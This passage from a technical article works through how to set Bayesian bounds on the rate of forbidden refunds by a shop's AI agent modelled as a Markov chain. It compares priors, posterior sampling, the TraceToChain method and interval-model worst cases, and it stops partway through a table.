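When a row has few counts, the posterior depends mostly on the prior. With four outputs and every prior parameter equal to 1, the 95% upper bound on the probability of the forbidden refund is 63% in a state with no visits, 21% after ten visits without one, and 2.9% after a hundred.

Baheri and Wei are stricter, setting a minimum number of visits for each row in advance. If a row falls short, they assume only its list of possible outcomes, so the forbidden refund could have any probability up to 1.

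They also discard every observation beyond that number. How often an agent enters a given state depends on what happened earlier in the run, and a standard confidence bound for a fixed sample size doesn't allow for that. Fixing the number beforehand solves the problem but leaves less data to use. In one test, their filter had to forbid 50.5% of the combinations of state and action, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data. A Bayesian assessor can keep every observation, because the likelihood is the same product whether or not anyone planned the counts, but the result then depends on the prior.

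Because each row is updated separately, the shop can also collect data for just a sparse row. Its engineers could make the payment service fail on purpose and record what the agent does next. If the agent behaves the same way after staged and real failures, these steps can be counted in the output row for R, and 2,600 more clean steps would lower that row's bound from 0.74% to 0.10%. The moves from those tests should be left out of the transition rows because the engineers chose the failure rate.

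In the ProbGuard experiments, Wang and colleagues learned each model of their household agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, from 30 runs per task. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the model's probabilities were within 0.1 of the truth, they would have needed between 530 and 100,000 runs. Self-driving cars stay in the same abstract state from one moment to the next more than 99.9% of the time, and adding one to the count of every possible move made the required number of runs impractically large. For the cars, the researchers switched to raw frequencies, which treat unseen moves as impossible. That can be acceptable in a monitor that only has to give useful warnings, but a safety case can't assume that an unsafe event is impossible because it hasn't appeared in the recorded runs.

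Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, object more generally to Dirichlet and Beta priors for catastrophic failures. They estimate transition probabilities row by row for underwater robots, and they accept Dirichlet priors for ordinary moves, where data soon outweigh the prior. But engineers who see a catastrophic failure normally redesign the robot, which makes the earlier data obsolete, so the record behind a safety claim nearly always contains no such failures. The same division appears in the refund agent's rows, where 18,616 moves determine the probability of going from W to R, but the 1 in Beta(1, 403) comes entirely from the prior.

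### Unfinished runs

In the refund example, every run stops after 20 steps by design, so the end of a run carries no information. If runs ended at varying times, the assessor would add "end" as a third entry in each transition row. With a prior parameter of 1 for each entry, the row for W would have the parameters 18,297, 321 and 985.

Some runs stop for reasons outside the model, such as a server crash or a time limit. The steps before the interruption are still valid observations, and the assessor should count them without recording the interruption as the end of the run. Leaving out interrupted runs can bias the estimates. If runs with many failed calls tend to reach the time limit, discarding them removes the recovery steps that the shop most needs data on.

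Pasanisi and colleagues, who study the reliability of industrial machines, state when an analyst can ignore why data are missing. The chance that an observation is missing must not depend on its value, and the process that causes the gaps must share no parameters with the process under study. Data lost in a server crash usually meet both conditions. If a supervisor stops a run on seeing the agent prepare an improper refund, the first condition fails because the output is missing as a result of what it would have been.

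Suppose five of the 400 recovery steps ended in a blocked attempt at the forbidden refund, and the log omitted those attempts. The posterior mean for the forbidden refund in R would be 1/399, or 0.25%. Counting the attempts as forbidden outputs raises it to 6/404, or 1.5%. The software should therefore log each output before any person or program can block it.

Gaps in the middle of a run cause a different difficulty. If the log shows W, then two missing steps, then R, the agent could have taken any of four paths, and the likelihood is again a sum. Pasanisi and colleagues use a procedure called Gibbs sampling:

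1. Fill the gaps with arbitrary states.
2. Count the moves in the completed log and draw each row at random from its Dirichlet posterior.
3. Use those rows to draw new states for the gaps, and return to step 2.

After many rounds, the drawn rows approximate the posterior given the incomplete log. The more steps are missing, the longer this takes.

### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies the row-by-row update to logs of language model agents in a method called TraceToChain. Its states are clusters of similar steps. The clustering starts with every step on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. With m clusters and two end states, success and failure, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

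(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of such moves and cᵢ is the number of all recorded moves out of i, endings included. This is the add-one estimate again. A run that was cut off contributes its moves but no ending. The paper calls the resulting estimates of the endings conservative when many runs are cut off. That is true of the chance of success, but if the estimated chance of ending in failure is too low, a safety claim errs in the dangerous direction.

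TraceToChain gives each probability two 95% intervals. One comes from the probability's Beta posterior. The other comes from the bootstrap, which builds many new logs, each the same size as the original, by drawing whole runs from it at random with replacement. It recomputes the estimates from each new log and measures how much they vary. The paper gives the widths of both intervals for seven agent designs, including ReAct and Reflexion. It derived the designs' transition probabilities from public summaries of agent failures.

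| Width of the 95% interval, range over seven designs | Dirichlet posterior | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest entry | 0.029 to 0.048 | 0.008 to 0.040 |
| Median entry | 0.108 to 0.116 | 0.084 to 0.103 |
| Widest entry | 0.238 to 0.337 | 0.208 to 0.291 |

The two methods roughly agree for a typical entry. Because the bootstrap resamples whole runs, it can also reflect steps within a run that are more alike than the model implies. But it fails for events that never occurred. Resampling the shop's 1,000 clean runs will never produce a forbidden refund, so the estimate in R will stay close to 1/404 and the interval will be far too narrow. The shop therefore has to use the posterior for the forbidden outputs. The interval for a typical entry, with a width of 0.11, is in any case much too wide to support a claim about 1 run in 1,000.

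Before using the fitted chain, TraceToChain applies two tests to it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how many steps the successful runs took with the distribution that the chain predicts. The other test asks whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the present one. It fits a chain of each kind and computes

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the chains with one and two states of memory, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free probabilities. This is a difference in the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. A negative Δ counts against the simpler chain. For the refund agent's moves, the longer memory raises the number of free probabilities from two to four, so the assessor should reject the simpler chain if the log-likelihood rises by more than 2.

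The paper reports results for both tests on artificial logs. All 30 logs from a true Markov chain with five states passed both tests. On 15 logs from a chain with two states of memory, the timing test rejected none, but the memory test rejected all 15, with Δ between −1,540 and −1,310. A model can match the timing of success even when it is wrong about which states lead to which, so TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

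Baheri and Wei test each row for memory by checking whether its outcomes depend on the state the agent came from. In the simulated file system, their test rejected none of the 15 rows it could be applied to. When they removed the record of whether the agent had confirmation for its task, it rejected four of seven. They stress that such a test can refute a choice of states but never certify it, and that it works only on rows with enough visits. For the refund agent, neither kind of test can show whether the chance of a forbidden refund depends on earlier failures, because the log contains no forbidden refunds to compare.

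The main result of *Measuring the Unmeasurable* is how closely its models predicted held-out runs. For each of the seven designs, the paper fitted a chain to 200 runs and used it to predict the probability of success within any number of steps up to 50. It then compared this prediction with the curve observed in 200 other runs. The largest gap between the two curves was 0.053 across all designs, and the median of the seven designs' largest gaps was 0.048. All seven passed the timing test.

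But all these runs were synthetic, generated from true Markov chains with some noise in the features and about 5% of the runs cut off. The result therefore shows only that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when the runs come from one. Even under these favourable conditions, the largest error in the predicted probability of success was 53 times the violation rate that the shop wants to rule out. The paper leaves the same test on real runs from two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench, for future work because it would need features recorded at every step.

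## From the posterior to a bound on the safety claim

The shop now has a posterior distribution for each row, but its claim is about θ, the probability that a 20-step run contains a forbidden refund. Each set of rows implies one value of θ, so the assessor can draw many sets from the posterior, calculate θ for each, and use the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty about θ.

### Violation as an absorbing state

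To calculate θ for known rows, the assessor adds a third state, V for violation, which is absorbing because the agent enters it on its first forbidden output and never leaves. *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, 2004) uses the same method for programs built from components, where the failure of any component leads to an absorbing failure state.

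Let u be the probability of moving from W to R, and v the probability of staying in R. The refund agent's moves then have these probabilities:

| From | To W | To R | To V |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1 − f_W)(1 − u) | (1 − f_W)u | f_W |
| R | (1 − f_R)(1 − v) | (1 − f_R)v | f_R |
| V | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let Q be the two-by-two block of moves between W and R. The first row of the matrix power Q^H gives the probabilities that an agent starting in W is in W or R after H steps without a violation. The sum of that row is the probability of a clean run, so

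θ_H = 1 − [(Q^H)(W, W) + (Q^H)(W, R)]

Substituting the posterior means for the unknown probabilities gives 0.00199 for 20 steps. The same rows give about 10% for 1,000 steps, so the claim has to state the run length.

As H grows, θ_H approaches 1, because the model has no other way for a run to end. For runs without a step limit, the assessor adds a second absorbing state for normal completion and reduces the entries of Q accordingly. Let r be the column of probabilities of entering V, which are f_W and f_R. A violation can happen at the first step, or after one clean step, or after two, and so on. Adding these cases gives

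θ_∞ = [(I + Q + Q² + …) r]_W = [N r]_W, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. N is the fundamental matrix. Its entry for states i and j is the expected number of steps that an agent starting in i spends in j before the run ends. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this matrix to calculate an agent's probability of success, and for a limit of d steps it replaces N with (I − Q^d)N. The same formula works for violations.

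Suppose the shop removed the 20-step limit and runs ended as often in each state as they did in the log. If violations are rare, the first row of N is then 19.6 and 0.4, which gives

θ ≈ 19.6 f_W + 0.4 f_R

This is also a good approximation for runs of exactly 20 steps, which spend the same average time in each state.

The fundamental matrix also gives the effect on θ_∞ of changing the probability of one move. To first order, a small change Δ in Q changes θ_∞ by [N Δ N r]_W. At the posterior means, an agent in R has a 0.0050 chance of a violation before the run ends, compared with 0.0020 for an agent in W. The agent spends 19.6 steps in W on average, so raising u by one percentage point adds about 19.6 × 0.01 × 0.0030, or 0.0006, to θ. A less reliable payment service could therefore raise θ by more than half of the claimed limit.

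For larger models, a program can derive the formula once and reuse it. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters for Quantitative Verification* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) does this with parametric model checking, which expresses the result as a ratio of polynomials in the unknown probabilities. The slow symbolic calculation happens in advance, and new data change only the numbers in the formula.

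### Drawing rows from the posterior

With a formula for θ, posterior sampling takes four steps:

1. Draw every row at random from its Dirichlet posterior.
2. Build Q from these rows and calculate θ.
3. Repeat many times, for example 100,000.
4. Take the average of the values of θ as the posterior mean, and the value that 95% of them fall below as the 95% credible bound.

One draw for the refund agent might have f_W = 0.00003, f_R = 0.004, u = 0.018 and v = 0.20, which gives θ = 0.0022. Over all draws, θ has a mean of 0.0020 and a 95% bound of 0.0047, almost five times the claimed limit of 0.001. θ is below that limit in about 27% of draws, which estimates the posterior probability that the claim is true, so the 1,000 clean runs don't support the claim.

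Each draw must keep the same rows for the whole run. A program that draws new rows at every step gets the same probability of a violation as one that uses the posterior means, because the uncertainty averages out within the run. Calculating θ from Q is much faster than simulating runs and counting violations, since most simulated runs would contain no violations.

The number of draws affects only the accuracy of the calculation. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the refund agent's bound is about 0.00005, or 1% of the bound.

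Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, start the same calculation from the claim. They first find the feasible set, which is every combination of parameters that meets the system's specification. Their confidence that the system meets its specification is the posterior probability of that set. They estimate this probability by sampling because the integral of a Dirichlet distribution over such a set is hard to solve analytically.

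They also describe the calculation as multiplying the probabilities that each parameter is within its own limits. This is correct only if each parameter's limits don't depend on the values of the others. For the refund agent, a high f_W is acceptable only if f_R is low. If the assessor only required each state to contribute less than 0.001 to θ, the product would be about 40% instead of 27%, because it would include cases where both contributions are under 0.001 but their sum is over the limit.

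In simulations, Polgreen and colleagues found the confidence least reliable when the true parameter was close to the edge of the feasible set. When the parameter is exactly on the edge, about half of the posterior lies on each side, however much data there is. The shop would have the same problem with an agent whose true violation rate was very near 1 in 1,000, and a long test might not settle the claim.

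### Why the posterior means are not enough

At the posterior means, the formula gives almost exactly the average of the sampled values, but it doesn't give the bound.

The mean is the probability that the next run will be a violation, taking into account both chance and uncertainty about the underlying rate. It is the right number for predicting how many violations the shop will see, which is about 20 in 10,000 runs. The safety claim instead requires the bound, which limits the underlying rate with a stated probability. After 3,000 clean runs with the same mix of states, the mean would be about 0.0007 and within the limit, but the bound would still be 0.0016, and the claim would have only an 80% probability of being true.

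The two calculations of the mean also agree closely only when θ is small. When violations are rare, θ is nearly a weighted sum of f_W and f_R, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Over longer periods, the probability of a violation may no longer be small, and the two calculations can differ. Suppose the shop wants the probability of at least one forbidden refund in the agent's next 400 recovery steps. Using the posterior mean of f_R, 1/404, gives 63%. Averaging over the posterior gives 400/803, or 50%, because many plausible values of f_R are so low that all 400 steps would probably pass without a forbidden refund.

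### A gamma approximation for clean records

For a clean record, a short formula explains where 0.002 and 0.0047 come from. Suppose N clean runs contain nᵢ steps in state i, and the forbidden output has the prior parameter a in every state. The posterior for fᵢ is a Beta distribution with first parameter a and a second parameter of about nᵢ. As with the Dirichlet distribution, one can build it from two independent gamma variables with a common scale by dividing the first by their sum. The first variable, Gᵢ, has shape a. When nᵢ is large, the sum stays close to nᵢ, so

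fᵢ ≈ Gᵢ / nᵢ

An average run spends nᵢ/N steps in state i. The state's contribution to θ is therefore

(nᵢ / N) × (Gᵢ / nᵢ) = Gᵢ / N

The number of steps cancels. With M states, θ is approximately the sum of M independent gamma variables of shape a, divided by N. That sum is itself a gamma variable, so

θ ≈ Gamma(M × a) / N

where the number in brackets is the shape and the scale is 1. The mean of θ is Ma/N and its standard deviation is √(Ma)/N.

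For the refund agent, M = 2, a = 1 and N = 1,000, so the mean is 0.002. A gamma variable with shape 2 exceeds x with probability e^(−x)(1 + x), which equals 0.05 at x = 4.744. Dividing by 1,000 gives a 95% bound of 0.00474. Adding the terms the approximation omits, including the uncertainty in the transition rows, lowers the bound only to 0.00471.

The cancellation also explains why W and R each contribute about 0.001 on average, although the agent spends far fewer steps in R.

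With this model and prior, the shop would need about 4,700 clean runs to support its claim, since that is the N at which 4.744/N equals 0.001. With a one-state model it would need about 3,000, because the 95% point of a gamma variable with shape 1 is 2.996. The second state raises the bound even though the agent's record is the same, because the prior adds *a* to each state.

The approximation requires the number of steps in each state to be much larger than the weight of that state's prior. Suppose a third state had only four clean steps in the 1,000 runs. With four outputs and every prior parameter equal to 1, its posterior mean for the forbidden refund would be 1/8. At 0.004 visits per run, it would contribute about 0.0005, half of what the formula gives. A state with no visits needs the full calculation, because the prior on the transitions into it also matters.

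Test runs must also visit the states in the same proportions as real runs. If the shop adds 2,600 clean recovery steps from staged failures, the contribution from R falls to an average of about 0.00013, and the 95% bound on θ falls from 0.0047 to 0.0031. More staged failures would barely lower the bound, because the uncertainty in W alone gives a bound of 0.0030. To get below that, the shop needs more steps of ordinary work.

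### Approximating the mean and variance

Before computers made sampling cheap, engineers often calculated the mean and variance of the result directly. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram call this the method of moments. It replaces θ with a straight-line approximation around the posterior means, known as a first-order Taylor expansion. The mean is then approximately θ at the posterior means, and the variance is

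Var(θ) ≈ Σ (∂θ/∂x)² Var(x) + 2 Σ (∂θ/∂x)(∂θ/∂y) Cov(x, y)

The first sum runs over the unknown probabilities and the second over pairs from the same row. Each derivative measures how much θ changes with one probability. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram also give second-order formulas, which are more accurate but need more derivatives and higher moments. They used Mathematica for the algebra, which is practical by hand only for small systems.

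For the refund agent, the first-order method gives a mean of 0.0020 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. Almost all of the variance comes from f_W and f_R, and only about 0.2% comes from uncertainty in the transition probabilities, so a more precise estimate of how often tool calls fail would hardly change the bound.

The mean and standard deviation don't determine a 95% bound, however. If the assessor assumes a normal distribution, the bound is 0.0020 + 1.645 × 0.0014, or 0.0043. This is too low, because the real distribution has a long upper tail. The normal curve also assigns about 8% probability to negative violation rates, which are impossible.

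Mitta and colleagues, whose learning agent has to judge risk before each action, avoid this assumption with Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with mean m and variance s², the probability of a value no higher than

m + s√(C/(1 − C))

is at least C. With C = 0.95, the square root is 4.36 and the refund agent's bound is 0.0081. The inequality has to cover every possible shape of distribution, which makes the bound much higher than necessary. It is also only approximate here, because the mean and variance come from a straight-line approximation.

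Mitta and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent crossing a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent rejected actions whose bound on the risk over the next two steps exceeded a limit of 1%, if it had a safer choice. They tried three priors and averaged each result over ten agents:

| Prior or method | Episodes | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,500 | 417.9 |
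| Weakly informative | 500 | 0.5 |
| Highly informative and accurate | 500 | 14.4 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for unsafe states | 1,500 | 990.5 |

The weak prior overestimated the chance of accidentally entering an unsafe state, so the agent stayed further from those states than it did with the accurate prior. With the uniform prior, every action near a hazard seemed too risky. The agent then chose the action with the lowest expected risk, although it initially knew nothing about the risks. The method was useful for steering an agent during learning, but the number of accidents depended heavily on the prior.

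A safety case has no such time pressure. An assessor can spend a few seconds on sampling, so there is little reason to use a two-moment approximation instead, except to check the program or to find out which rows cause the uncertainty.

### Taking the worst case in every row

An interval Markov model gives each unknown probability a range instead of a distribution. The assessor then looks for the combination of values within these ranges that makes a violation most likely.

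Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard method for a Markov decision process. They compute an interval for each transition from its counts and divide the permitted chance of error equally among the transitions. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a total of 5% gives at least 95% confidence that the whole model contains the true system. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain, so each gets a larger share and a narrower interval. Both papers use intervals that need no prior, but the same construction works with credible bounds from a Dirichlet posterior.

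When the ranges in different rows are independent, the assessor can find the worst case by working backwards from the end of the run. If V_h(s) is the highest probability of a violation in the next h steps from state s, then V₀(s) = 0 and

V_h(s) = max [f_s + (1 − f_s) Σ t(s′ | s) V_(h−1)(s′)]

where the sum is over the next state s′ and the maximum is over the permitted values for state s. This is a form of the robust Bellman equation. For the refund agent, recovery is always more dangerous than ordinary work, so the worst case puts all four unknown numbers at their upper ends.

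Dividing the 5% equally among the four numbers gives each a 98.75% upper bound. These bounds are 0.022% for f_W, 1.08% for f_R, 1.9% for u and 26% for v. Together they give an upper bound of 0.0095 on θ, twice the bound from sampling. The posterior probability that θ lies below 0.0095 is about 99.9%, so this bound is much more cautious than its nominal 95% level implies.

| Method | 95% bound on θ |
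|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.0047 |
| Gamma approximation | 0.0047 |
| Mean and variance, assuming a normal distribution | 0.0043 |
| Mean and variance, with Cantelli's inequality | 0.0081 |
| Worst case in every row | 0.0095 |

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) explains why such bounds are higher than necessary. A region that contains all the true transition probabilities gives a guarantee for every policy the agent might follow and every way of valuing the outcomes, but an assessor usually needs one for a single policy and outcome. The paper's method draws rows from the posterior and shapes the region around the outcome that matters, while still allowing a worst case in each row. The shop needs even less, because its agent is fixed and it has only one question, which it can answer directly by sampling.

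Schnitzer and colleagues point out that interval models are also overly cautious because they treat transitions as unrelated, when several often depend on the same unknown quantity. In their example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities. Separate intervals allow a channel to be reliable at one position and unreliable at another, although its reliability never changes. They therefore convert all the intervals into limits on the shared reliabilities, which gave much tighter bounds from the same data in their experiments.

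Dependence between rows can also make a sampled bound too low. The refund agent's posterior treats f_W and f_R as independent, so few draws have high values for both. If the two probabilities always rose and fell together while each kept its own posterior distribution, the 95% bound would be 0.0060 instead of 0.0047. The worst-case bound of 0.0095 covers this possibility, so it is a useful second figure when the engineers can't justify independence, though it is too cautious to be the main estimate.

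### The underwater robot

*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) makes the most complete use of intervals for this kind of problem. It simulates an underwater vehicle that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans them with a water jet. Cleaning can succeed, fail, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the vehicle. After a failed attempt, the vehicle has to decide whether to retry or move on to the next chain.

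Their model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which uses rates instead of probabilities per step. If an event has rate λ, the probability that it happens within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). For events that happen regularly, such as failed cleaning attempts, they use a gamma prior with mean rate λ₀ and a weight of t₀ units of time. After n events in time t, the posterior mean rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

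This works like the Dirichlet update, with time in place of the number of observations. Because experts may disagree about the prior, Zhao and colleagues let t₀ and λ₀ each vary within a range and calculate the lowest and highest posterior means. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does the same for transition probabilities, with one range for the prior probability and another for the number of samples the prior is equivalent to.

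Suppose λ₀ lies between 0.016 and 0.018, t₀ lies between 10 and 20, and the vehicle records one failure in 30 units of time. The posterior mean then lies between 0.026 and 0.030. This range is wider than the prior range because the observed rate, 0.033, conflicts with the experts' beliefs, so the posterior mean depends more on how much weight those beliefs have.

The vehicle's record contains no catastrophic damage, so estimating its rate needs a different approach. Zhao and colleagues ask only for the prior probability that the rate falls in each of a few ranges. They put about 88% below a limit of 1 to 2 in 100 million per unit of time, about 10% between that limit and one ten times higher, and the rest above. Many priors fit these probabilities, so the method finds the lowest and highest posterior means they can produce. This extends conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the worst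 conclusion that any prior consistent with the stated beliefs allows.

If the experts leave 2% of the prior probability in a top range with no upper limit, the highest possible posterior mean after a time t without damage is about 0.0075/t. After 100 units of time this is 0.000075, hundreds of times higher than either stated limit. This worst case depends almost entirely on that 2%, and the experts' precise statements about very low rates hardly affect it.

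A model checker combines the ranges into intervals for the whole mission. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle considers only plans that keep the probability of catastrophic failure at or below 5% and the expected energy use within the remaining battery charge. It then chooses one that cleans the most chains. At the third chain of the simulated mission, all eight plans were acceptable before the first attempt, seven after one failed attempt and five after two. The third attempt succeeded. The vehicle dropped plans because they would have used too much energy, so this part of the mission shows the method updating its decisions but doesn't test its estimate of the risk of damage.

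The model checker used almost all the computing time, which grew exponentially with the number of chains still to clean. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that building the model takes expertise and that even partial priors can be hard to obtain.

Unlike the refund agent's credible bound, each of their intervals contains the posterior means that different priors would give but leaves out the uncertainty around each mean. If every prior gave the refund agent a mean violation rate of 0.002, such an interval would shrink to that number, even though the rate could plausibly be 0.0047 under the prior used here. The shop can cover both kinds of uncertainty by repeating the sampling for every prior it considers reasonable and reporting the highest 95% bound.

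## How the choice of prior changes the bound

The shop's 95% bound of 0.0047 assumes a prior with a parameter of 1 for every output. Other standard priors give bounds from zero to 0.0047 for the same 1,000 clean runs, because the log contains no forbidden refunds that would reduce the prior's influence.

### Four default priors

A default prior is a prior statisticians use when they have no specific knowledge of the problem. The common defaults for a row give every output the same parameter, a, and differ only in the value of a. *Inference with Multinomial Data* (de Campos and Benavoli) compares such priors and lists four of them by total weight. Here they are for the refund agent's row of four outputs.

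| Prior | Parameter for each output | Total weight | Prior probability that the forbidden refund is below 1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Bayes–Laplace) | 1 | 4 | 3% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 2 | 13% |
| Perks | 1/4 | 1 | 28% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For k outputs, the total weight is k under the uniform prior and k/2 under the Jeffreys prior, so it grows with the number of outputs. Perks's prior always has a total weight of 1, so each output gets 1/k.

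For a single unknown probability p, *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains three of these priors by the scale on which each is flat. The uniform prior is flat in p itself. Jeffreys's prior is flat in arcsin(2p − 1), a scale that stretches the regions near 0 and 1. Haldane's prior is flat in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so it gives about as much weight to the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as to the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The log-odds scale has no ends, so Haldane's prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite.

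The first three priors all give the forbidden refund a mean probability of 1/4 per step, but they spread the probability around that mean differently. A smaller parameter puts more weight on rows in which the agent nearly always produces the same output, so refund probabilities near 0 and near 1 both become more likely. As the parameter approaches zero, the prior comes to describe an agent that produces only one output in each state. That output has a one-in-four chance of being the forbidden refund, but observing one permitted output in a state rules out the refund there.

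### The refund agent under each prior

With two states and 1,000 clean runs, the gamma approximation, Gamma(M × a)/N, gives these results for the three usable priors.

| Prior | Mean of θ | 95% bound on θ | Probability that θ is below 0.001 | Clean runs needed for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0020 | 0.0047 | 27% | about 4,700 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 63% | about 3,000 |
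| Perks | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 84% | about 1,900 |

An assessor using the uniform prior would conclude that the agent probably breaks the limit, and one using Perks's prior that it probably meets the limit. Neither could make the claim with 95% probability after 1,000 runs.

Under Haldane's prior, the posterior density for the forbidden refund in R is proportional to f⁻¹(1 − f)³⁹⁹, which rises so steeply near f = 0 that the area under it is infinite. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, point out that this happens whenever any category has a count of zero. If the assessor takes the limit as the prior's parameter shrinks to zero, all the posterior probability ends up at f = 0 and the bound is zero. The bound would be zero after one permitted output or after 20,000, so it doesn't reflect how much testing the agent has had.

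A very small positive parameter keeps the area finite, but the bound then depends almost entirely on that arbitrary setting. The shop's bound is about 0.0010 with a parameter of 0.1, 0.00005 with 0.01, and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 0.001. Berger and colleagues warn about vague priors of this kind. An improper posterior usually makes the computation fail, whereas a barely proper one gives an answer that looks normal.

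The same sensitivity appears in medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the 95% upper bound on the risk rises from almost zero to 1.8% as a goes from 0 to 1. With only ten patients, it would rise from almost zero to 23.8%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that the usual "noninformative" priors are not really noninformative in such cases, and note that these priors put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which no doctor would have believed of a contrast agent.

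### The case for each default

Berger and colleagues argue for a small Dirichlet parameter. In their example there are 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's prior adds 1/2 to each of the 998 empty categories, so the two categories that contain all the data together get less than 1% of the probability. The uniform prior gives them even less. To find a better value, Berger and colleagues compared the posterior for each category with the one they would use if that category alone mattered. For every sample size they tried, the average discrepancy was smallest when the parameter was about 0.8/k, where k is the number of categories. They recommend roughly 1/k, which is Perks's prior.

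*A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) argues that this prior is inadequate when some counts are zero, and finds no reason to depart from the uniform prior. Another argument for the uniform prior is that it agrees with the rule of three, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit after n trials without an event. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that only one other common default prior does so.

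Tuyl's objection is the more relevant of the two for the shop because it concerns an output with a count of zero. But the uniform prior gives the rule of three's bound of 3/N only when there is a single unknown probability. The refund agent has two unknown probabilities, one in each state, and a uniform prior on both rows gives a bound of 4.7/N on θ. Jeffreys's prior happens to give 3/N here because its two parameters of 1/2 add up to 1.

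De Campos and Benavoli judge the priors by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. They conclude that the total weight should shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of categories. For four outputs and a large sample, they would allow a weight of at most 0.74, which would lower the shop's bound to about 0.0016.

Mean squared error is a poor guide for a safety claim because it penalizes underestimating the risk no more than overestimating it by the same amount. With two outcomes and plenty of data, de Campos and Benavoli find that the uniform prior gives a lower error than the raw frequency only if the true probability lies between about 0.15 and 0.85. Violations are much rarer than that, so by this standard the best estimate would be the raw frequency, which is zero when no violations have been observed.

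The uniform prior gives the highest bound of the four. That is cautious when the claim is that θ is below a limit, but the same figure can be incautious in other uses. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn with a disorder who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the posterior mean from a prior based on what experts knew of the test.

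The shop would have a similar problem if it later compared a new version of the agent with the old one, because an inflated violation rate for the old agent would make the new one look like an improvement. Salako and Muhammad (2025) make the general point in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that whether a prior is conservative depends on the data, the statistical model and the claim.

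### Splitting a state raises the bound

The number of states affects the bound as much as the parameter does. Suppose the engineers split W and R into ten finer states, such as ordinary work before and after the first look-up, and keep a parameter of 1 for every output. If the agent has taken many steps in each state, θ approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 1/1,000. The 95% bound rises from 0.0047 to 0.016, even though the log still contains the same 1,000 clean runs.

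| Number of states | Uniform | Jeffreys | Perks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 0.0047 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.0157 | 0.0092 | 0.0055 |

With ten states and the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the agent meets the claim is about 1 in 9 million after 1,000 runs without a violation. An assessor who accepted this result would be almost certain that the agent commits more than one violation per 1,000 runs.

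The arithmetic is correct, but changing the model also changed the prior. Under the new prior, each of the ten states is a separate place where a hazard could exist, with substantial probability. Engineers who split a state to make the Markov assumption more accurate seldom intend to assume this.

This matters for TraceToChain, which sets every parameter to 1 and chooses the number of states by clustering, using a silhouette score that doesn't measure safety. In the illustrative models in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the number of states ranges from 5 to 12. If there were no failures in N runs, and every state had many steps, the 95% bound on the probability of failure would be about 9.2/N with five states and about 18.2/N with twelve. The paper does not try any parameter value other than 1.

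One remedy is to fix the sum of the forbidden parameters over all the states and divide it equally among them. If the sum is 1, each of the two states gets 1/2 and each of ten would get 1/10, and the shop's bound stays at about 0.0030 however finely the engineers divide the agent's behaviour. However, using more states then makes the prior on each row more extreme. With a parameter of 1/10, much of the prior probability lies very close to zero, so the assessor assumes that most states are probably almost free of the hazard but a few may not be. That assumption may be sensible for an agent, but the assessor needs to justify it.

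### Changing the list of outputs

The prior also depends on how the outputs are listed, even when the agent and its log stay the same. With four outputs, every symmetric prior gives the forbidden refund a mean probability of 1/4 per step. If the shop divides its three permitted outputs into 30 finer kinds, the mean falls to 1/31. If it instead divides the forbidden refund into four kinds (too large, too late, paid twice, sent to the wrong account), the mean probability of a forbidden output rises to 4/7.

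| List of outputs | Uniform | Jeffreys | Perks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 permitted, 1 forbidden | 0.0047 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 |
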